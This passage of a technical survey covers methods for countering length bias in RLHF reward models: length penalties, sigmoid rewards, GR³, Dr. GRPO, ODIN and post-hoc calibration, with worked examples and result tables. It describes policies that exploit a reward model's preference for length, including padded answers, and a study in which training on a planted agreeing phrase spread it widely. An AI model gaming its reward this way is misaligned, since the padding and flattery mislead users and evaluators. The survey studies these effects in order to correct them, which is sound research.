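where N is a length they did not want answers to exceed, and σ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. If N were 200 and σ were 0.5, an answer of 100 tokens would gain 0.25, one of 200 tokens would gain nothing, and one of 300 tokens would lose 0.25.

With the length penalty, training worked only on RLCD, the synthetic conversations. Answers there averaged 72 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO and 59 before training. Judges preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the starting model's answers, so the penalized model kept about half of the improvement. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward never rose during training, and stricter versions of the penalty failed in the same way. This is unsurprising for WebGPT, where only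 2% of the reward gain under standard PPO had appeared at a fixed length. But on Stack more than half of the gain had, so the policy should still have been able to improve under the penalty.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found where the penalty belongs by repeating DPO's derivation with a price on length. The optimal policy becomes

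π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + α|y| + a term that is the same for every answer to x.

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the last term and leaves the usual DPO loss with one addition:

−log σ(β·log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β·log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

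At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero. Suppose α is 0.01. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the new term is 1, the formula gives the label a probability of 73%, and the pair's weight in the policy update is 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the probability is 27% and the weight is 0.73. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5. The loss therefore discounts preferences for longer answers as partly due to length and gives more weight to preferences for shorter ones.

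Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries). Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were only a little longer than the starting model's.

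At the same β, the length term made no statistically significant difference to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's. Park and colleagues found a benefit when they compared models whose answers were equally long. Ordinary DPO also produces short answers when β is raised to 0.5, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. Models with the length term and a lower β wrote equally short answers, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% higher on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Unlike the KL penalty, a length penalty leaves the policy free to change in other ways.

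Some of those other changes may also be stylistic, but the study measured only length and win rate. In later work on overoptimization in DPO, a length correction did not stop quality from eventually falling.

### Clipping and sigmoid rewards

A cap on scores can weaken the push toward any stylistic feature, including ones nobody has thought to measure. Reward clipping, the simplest version, treats every score above c as c and every score below −c as −c. Two answers that score above the cap get the same reward, as two passing answers do under a pass/fail reward, so training no longer favors the longer one or the better one. *ODIN* found that a well-chosen c raised win rates for answers near the starting length, while a cap of 1 hindered learning because the policy earned no extra reward for better answers above the cap.

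Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their reward is

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer from the reference model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and no answer can get more than 1. At the start, a raw gain of 0.15 is worth about 0.037. For an answer already four points ahead of the reference, the same gain is worth less than 0.003.

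*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier proposed taking the logarithm of a similar sigmoid. The logarithm levels off for good answers but keeps falling for bad ones, so training concentrates on prompts where the policy still does poorly. The logarithm also makes several reward models easier to combine. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so an answer must be good on every measure to get a high total, and an excellent score for helpfulness can't make up for a terrible one for safety.

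Fu and colleagues compared these rewards by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over the data. They measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
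| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

This kind of clipping may have failed because its limits move with the running mean of the policy's scores, so the cap rises as the scores rise. When the researchers used a fixed cap instead, lowering it reduced reward hacking.

The sigmoid helps less than the table suggests. A win rate of 0.1% means training on the raw score had ruined the model, and developers would have stopped long before that. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Mainly, it keeps the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training on the raw score did not collapse, and the sigmoid helped less.

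The sigmoid also helped less with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that GRPO lacks. Bounding the reward prevents very large values from destabilizing the critic. If they are right, much of the benefit in PPO comes from steadier training rather than from less pressure on style.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably another reason. If the reference answer scored 3.20, the sigmoid would turn the scores of the four correct answers from the beginning (7.10, 7.15, 7.20 and 7.35) into 0.9802, 0.9811, 0.9820 and 0.9845. This shrinks the gaps between the scores, but dividing by the standard deviation widens them again. The resulting advantages are −1.11, −0.52, +0.05 and +1.58, nearly the same as the −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60 without the sigmoid. A hard cap at 7 would make the four scores equal,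 so all four advantages would be zero.

### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, combine a sigmoid reward with a length penalty designed for GRPO. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

R × 1/(1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄).

Here R is the original reward, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. An answer therefore counts as long only relative to others for the same prompt, so a hard problem that needs 5,000 tokens has a larger allowance than an easy one that needs 500.

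Multiplying has a different effect from subtracting when an answer is bad. The example below uses pass/fail rewards, an average length of 1,000 tokens and α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues used for mathematics.

| Answer | Tokens | R | R − 0.33·ℓ/ℓ̄ | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Correct | 1,400 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Wrong | 400 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |

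The subtracted penalty makes the short wrong answer score 0.40 higher than the long one. If all four answers were wrong, it would train the model only to be brief. GR³ gives every wrong answer zero, so the model gains from brevity only when its answer is right. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties of every strength they tried rapidly shortened answers and lowered the task reward.

Earlier methods for mathematics avoided this problem by penalizing length only in correct answers. A graded reward has no obvious threshold at which an answer counts as correct. When Li and colleagues tried various thresholds for chat, every version did worse than ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the starting model's.

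The multiplication works only if R is never negative. A reward of −2 multiplied by 0.5 becomes −1, so a negative score would improve with length. For chat, Li and colleagues therefore needed a function like the sigmoid, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. For each prompt, they sample eight answers, score each with the reward model, subtract the score of a reference answer, apply the sigmoid, multiply by the length factor, and calculate the GRPO advantages from the results.

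To choose α, they consider an answer with the highest reward in its group and average length. Its advantage should not be negative, or training would discourage a typical good answer. They measure how often this condition holds in a short trial at the start of training, then choose the largest α that meets it almost always, for example in 99.9% of groups. This can't protect every good answer, because when all the answers in a group are equally good, those longer than average get lower rewards than the rest, however small α is. In practice, they discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

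Accuracy depends on the choice of α. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was 30.0% before training, 39.6% after GRPO and 45.2% after GR³ with α = 0.33. With α = 1, it was only 34.9%. On the easier MATH500 problems, setting α = 1 cut solutions from 5,399 tokens to 848, but accuracy ended slightly below its level before training.

For chat, α was just 0.00133, presumably because graded scores within a group are close together and a stronger penalty would outweigh the differences between them. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps with reasoning mode turned off. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, unlike the Arena-Hard-Auto scores.

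| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

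On Qwen3-8B, GRPO doubled the average length of Arena-Hard-Auto answers, while GR³ kept it almost unchanged. GR³ raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8, but ordinary GRPO achieved most of that gain, reaching 90.6. The benefit of GR³ was a similar score with answers half as long, which is a good result because LLM judges tend to favor long answers.

Qwen3-4B's results show why the correction for length matters. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score.

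Ordinary GRPO doubled the length even though its reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had looked nearly neutral about length when Fein and colleagues compared its scores for answers to the same prompt. A reward model can evidently look neutral on a fixed set of answers and still make a policy verbose. The policy may have exploited a slight preference for length or produced longer kinds of answer that those tests didn't include, and some of the added text may have been useful. The sigmoid was part of the set-up for chat, so ordinary GRPO seems to have used it too, in which case it did not prevent the growth.

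A penalty as small as 0.00133 can still favor shorter answers once scores are high. Doubling an answer's length from the group average lowers its reward by 0.13%. Early in training, when answers score about as well as the reference, a raw lead of half a point raises the sigmoid from 0.50 to 0.62, so the penalty is negligible. When both answers are about six points ahead of the reference, the same lead raises the sigmoid only from 0.9975 to 0.9985, which is less than the penalty for doubling the length. GRPO then magnifies the difference in favor of the shorter answer.

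This would explain why answers in Li and colleagues' chat training first grew longer and then shrank under GR³, but kept growing under GRPO. They attribute the pattern to multiplication, which makes the penalty grow with the reward. The sigmoid probably contributes more to the timing, because its slope falls about a hundredfold between zero and six points, while the reward can only double, from 0.5 to 1.

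The results for mathematics don't depend on a sigmoid. On AIME 2024, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1% and shortened its responses from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. GR³ raised the same model's accuracy to 60.1% and shortened its responses to 7,923 tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter solutions concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. In chat, they measured length and a judge's verdict, but not formatting, flattery or confidence. A length penalty may leave all three unchanged.

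### Longer answers without a reward model

Outputs can also grow without a reward model. Reasoning models trained with pass/fail rewards often write longer and longer solutions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) traces part of this growth to the way GRPO averages its loss, whereas researchers have commonly taken the growth as a sign that the models are learning to reason.

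The bias comes from dividing by answer length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because each token of a short one gets a larger positive push. Whether outputs get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the model is right, so the bias should lengthen them most on problems the model usually fails.

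The correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the answer's length. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with competition mathematics and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy.

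Some growth remained after the correction, and it may reflect useful reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, as the explanation predicts. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that good and bad answers roughly balance in GRPO, which keeps the effect small. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probability of a whole answer rather than of single tokens.

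Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, though PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used in 2023. If their version had the same code, it may have helped make their model's answers longer. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, since answers did not get longer when they trained on harmlessness preferences.

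With a graded reward, the reward model may favor length, and the loss may also penalize long, below-average answers too lightly. Loss averaging should mainly lengthen the worse answers and slightly favor brevity in the better ones, while a reward model that favors length should also lengthen answers that are already good. A developer could therefore look for each cause by tracking the length of high- and low-scoring answers separately. Dropping the division by the standard deviation should also make a sigmoid reward work as intended. In the example with four correct answers, the sigmoid would then shrink the differences in advantage to less than a fiftieth of their original size, instead of leaving them almost unchanged.

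## ODIN: a reward model with a separate head for length

Developers have to tune a length penalty to offset the reward model's preference for length, which remains in place. *ODIN* proposes a reward model that learns this preference in a separate output, which developers then discard.

### Two heads and three losses

An ordinary reward model multiplies its last hidden state h by a row of weights, called a head, to get the score. ODIN has two heads that read the same hidden state. One produces a quality score, r^Q = W_Q·h, and the other a length score, r^L = W_L·h. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred:

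−log σ(r^Q(x, y_w) + r^L(x, y_w) − r^Q(x, y_l) − r^L(x, y_l)).

If labelers chose an answer partly for its length, the length head can account for that part of the choice, and the quality head doesn't have to. But this loss alone doesn't determine which head learns what. The second loss does:

|ρ(r^Q, L)| − ρ(r^L, L).

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch. If the quality score had a correlation of 0.45 with length and the length score had one of 0.60, the loss would be −0.15. With correlations of 0.05 and 0.95, it would be −0.90. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.

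The third loss, |W_Q·W_L|, is zero when the two rows of weights are perpendicular. A change in the hidden state along W_L then alters the length score but not the quality score. Setting W_Q to zero would easily minimize the last two losses, so the researchers normalize the weights to prevent it. ODIN separates directions in the hidden state during training, while Fein and colleagues did so in finished reward models, using null-space projection.

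Before reinforcement learning starts, developers discard the length head and use r^Q alone as the reward. In the invented example below, A and B are equally good, and C is as long as B but better.

| Answer | Tokens | r^Q | r^L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 300 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| C | 300 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

With the sum as the reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would make B 7.4 times as likely as A if both started equally likely. Without the length head, A and B both score 2.0, so training favors neither, and C still scores 0.2 higher than both.

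The researchers trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. On test data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN. Accuracy in predicting the labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The second loss removed most of the correlation, since τ was already −0.04 without the third.

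### Frontiers of win score against length

To test the policies trained with these rewards, the researchers had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts. They summarized the verdicts as

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons,

so 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties give a score of 70. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so a single score per method would reward verbosity. *ODIN* therefore plots every policy by its average length and its win score, and draws a frontier through the policies that no other policy from the same method beats at the same or a shorter length.

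Suppose one method produces policies that score 60 at 220 tokens and 66 at 260, while another produces policies that score 63 and 70 at those lengths. Comparing the first method's 260-token policy with the second's 220-token policy would make the first method look better, 66 to 63. Comparing the frontiers shows that the second method scores higher at both lengths.

Drawing a frontier takes many training runs. The search for PPO covered up to 324 combinations of settings, including the KL weight and the learning rate, and the researchers evaluated three checkpoints from each run. A method with more runs has more chances of a lucky high score. This favored the ordinary reward model, because its results included extra runs with reward clipping and length penalties.

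ODIN still had the higher frontier at average lengths of 210 tokens and above, with both PPO and ReMax. (Vicuna-7B's own answers averaged 220 tokens.) ReMax is a simpler algorithm than PPO and has no critic. Its baseline for judging a sampled answer is the score of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies at three average lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens, and used 60 prompts for each comparison. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a larger margin at the longer ones. The researchers had told them to value brevity, but matching the average lengths limits how much this could have helped ODIN. The study is small, but it used human readers, which most tests of length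 corrections don't.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of text that ODIN removed. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the policy trained with ODIN replied in 18 tokens that this was incorrect and that the sum was 8. The policy trained with a length penalty used 69 tokens. It gave the same correction, repeated it, said it was glad to have helped and invited more questions.

### How much preference for length remained

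ODIN is less neutral about length than its near-zero correlation suggests. In 66% of the test pairs, labelers preferred the longer answer. On those pairs, ODIN's accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary reward model. On pairs where labelers preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy was 45.4%, up from 39.3% but still worse than chance. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, less often than the ordinary model did (78%) but more often than labelers preferred it (66%).

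Both results are possible because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 120 tokens, the answers to another have 300 and 320, and in each pair the shorter answer scores 1.0 and the longer 1.1. The longer answer wins both comparisons, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is only 0.10.

Training may even encourage this. The ranking loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so lowering every score on prompts that attract long answers leaves the loss unchanged. Doing so can bring the pooled correlation between score and length to zero while the longer answer still scores higher within each prompt. PPO and ReMax would then still reward length to some extent. Measuring the correlation among several answers to one prompt, as Fein and colleagues did for other reward models,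 would show whether this happened.

### Other ways to remove length from the reward

Shen and colleagues used an earlier version of the same idea in 2023. They trained two reward models together, with a small model that received noisy input serving as the length head. Their method, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' outputs during training. No loss includes a length term, so the researchers also relied on the small model's limited capacity and high learning rate to make it learn simple patterns.

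The small model did learn to favor length, or something close to it. When PPO started from a model fine-tuned on instructions from the Alpaca dataset, answers grew 34% longer with an ordinary reward model, 33% longer with the small model alone, and 14% longer with the large model from the pair. People preferred the large model's answers to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. But the rank correlation between score and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14, so much of the bias remained.

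*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents causal reward modeling, which sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty when the distributions of scores in two bins differ. The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on the shape and spread of the scores as well as their average, so it can detect patterns that a correlation misses.

In one version, the penalty applies to all answers together. A second, conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers, so longer answers can still score higher on average. Suppose preferred answers score 1 on average and rejected ones 0, at every length. If labelers preferred 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones, the long ones would average 0.6 and the short ones 0.4. Only the first version would penalize this difference.

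Both versions had higher frontiers than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The paper shows these results only as plots, and its clearest numbers are about agreement with the user. The researchers built a dataset in which 80% of the preferred answers began with "Yes, you are right." After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%. But the users' suggestions in these prompts were correct, so the experiment shows that the method can suppress a planted phrase but provides little evidence about agreement with false claims.

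Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that earlier corrections assume a linear relationship between length and score. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict that model's score from an answer's length alone. Finally, they train the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They switch between training the two models every eight steps so the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

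The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases declining slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore penalize long answers too much. If each of the first 100 tokens added 0.002 to the score and later ones added nothing, a penalty of 0.002 per token would subtract 0.6 from a 300-token answer that had gained only 0.2 from its length.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO training on pairs that each reward model had labeled. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before DPO.

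| Reward model | Length-corrected win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6% | 254 |
| With a length penalty | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 62.2% | 174 |

ODIN did better when the reward models picked the best of eight answers. Its win rate was 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary model and 72.6% for bias fitting. The advantage of a curve over a line is probably not the whole explanation, since ODIN's second loss had also brought rank correlations close to zero in the original experiments.

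Developers can also correct the scores without retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the typical score at each length, they apply locally weighted regression to a large set of scored answers. This method fits a line to the answers nearest in length and gives the closest ones the most weight. They then subtract the estimate for an answer's length from its score.

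Suppose answers typically score 1.0 at about 500 characters and 1.6 at about 1,500 characters. A short answer that scores 1.2 is then 0.2 above the typical score for its length, while a long one that scores 1.5 is 0.1 below. The correction ranks the short answer higher, although its original score was lower.

Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.293 to 0.023. A version that applies a length penalty before the regression raised average accuracy by 3.11 points. Choosing DPO pairs with corrected scores instead of the original ones raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B.

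The regression adapts to each reward model's scale, unlike a fixed penalty per token. But it pools different prompts, and Fein and colleagues found that some correlation remained among answers to the same prompt.

### When longer answers are better

Such corrections assume that the average true reward is the same for answers of every length, as Huang and colleagues state explicitly. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more of what the reader needs, a score uncorrelated with length can't fully reflect quality. If quality and length were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, removing everything that varies with length would also remove a quarter of the variance in quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favor detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

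Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this drawback by training ODIN on the WebGPT comparisons. ODIN's accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model. Its error rate was higher than the ordinary model's when the preferred answer was longer (45% against 19%) and lower when the preferred answer was shorter (39% against 64%).

The researchers call the first group "length-sensitive" and see the errors there as evidence that ODIN neglects readers who want detail. But they sorted the pairs by which answer the labeler had chosen, so any reward model that stops favoring length will make more errors in that group, whatever readers want. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence, although the errors still include every case in which ODIN rejected a padded answer that the labeler had chosen just for its length.

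The accuracy figures from the three studies that trained ODIN also let us estimate how often each reward model scored the longer answer higher. The figure for how often labelers preferred the longer answer in WebGPT comes from the 2023 study of three RLHF tasks.

| Study and data | Longer answer preferred by labelers | By ordinary reward model | By ODIN | Change in accuracy with ODIN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
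| *ODIN*, OpenAssistant | 66% | 78% | 73% | −0.9 |
| Bu and colleagues, WebGPT | 56% | 73% | 48% | −4.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic dialogues | 58% | 65% | 63% | −0.1 |

In all three studies, the ordinary reward models exaggerated the labelers' preference for length. ODIN lost little accuracy where it removed only part of the excess, and much more where it chose the longer answer less often than the labelers did. Three studies with different data can't establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a moderate correction sacrifices little accuracy and that removing the preference for length entirely sacrifices more. On the Anthropic dialogues, bias fitting chose the longer answer about 57% of the time, close to the labelers' rate, and lost 0.4 points of accuracy.

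The frontier comparison in *ODIN* partly addresses the objection. When two answers are equally long, any part of the score that depends only on length is the same for both, so removing it can't change their order. A policy that wins at a given average length therefore wins because its answers have better content. However, the comparison doesn't show which length readers would prefer, or whether the policy gives longer answers to the questions that need them.

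Bu and colleagues try to preserve that flexibility by keeping the length head. They add a third head that reads only the prompt and produces a weight w(x), and the reward becomes

r^Q + w(x)·r^L.

A request for a detailed explanation can then get a large weight, while a simple factual question can get a weight near zero. This reward model predicted the labels 63.2% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model, and its scores had a −0.02 correlation with length.

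After PPO, GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Mean tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – | – |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| With a weight for each prompt | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

ODIN's policy nearly matched the ordinary one, and its answers were 21% shorter. Since LLM judges often favor longer answers, human readers might have rated it higher. The same bias could explain part of the other policy's lead over ODIN, because that policy's answers were 22 tokens longer and the study did not compare the two at equal length. Restoring the length head also restores an open-ended reward for longer answers on any prompt with a positive weight.
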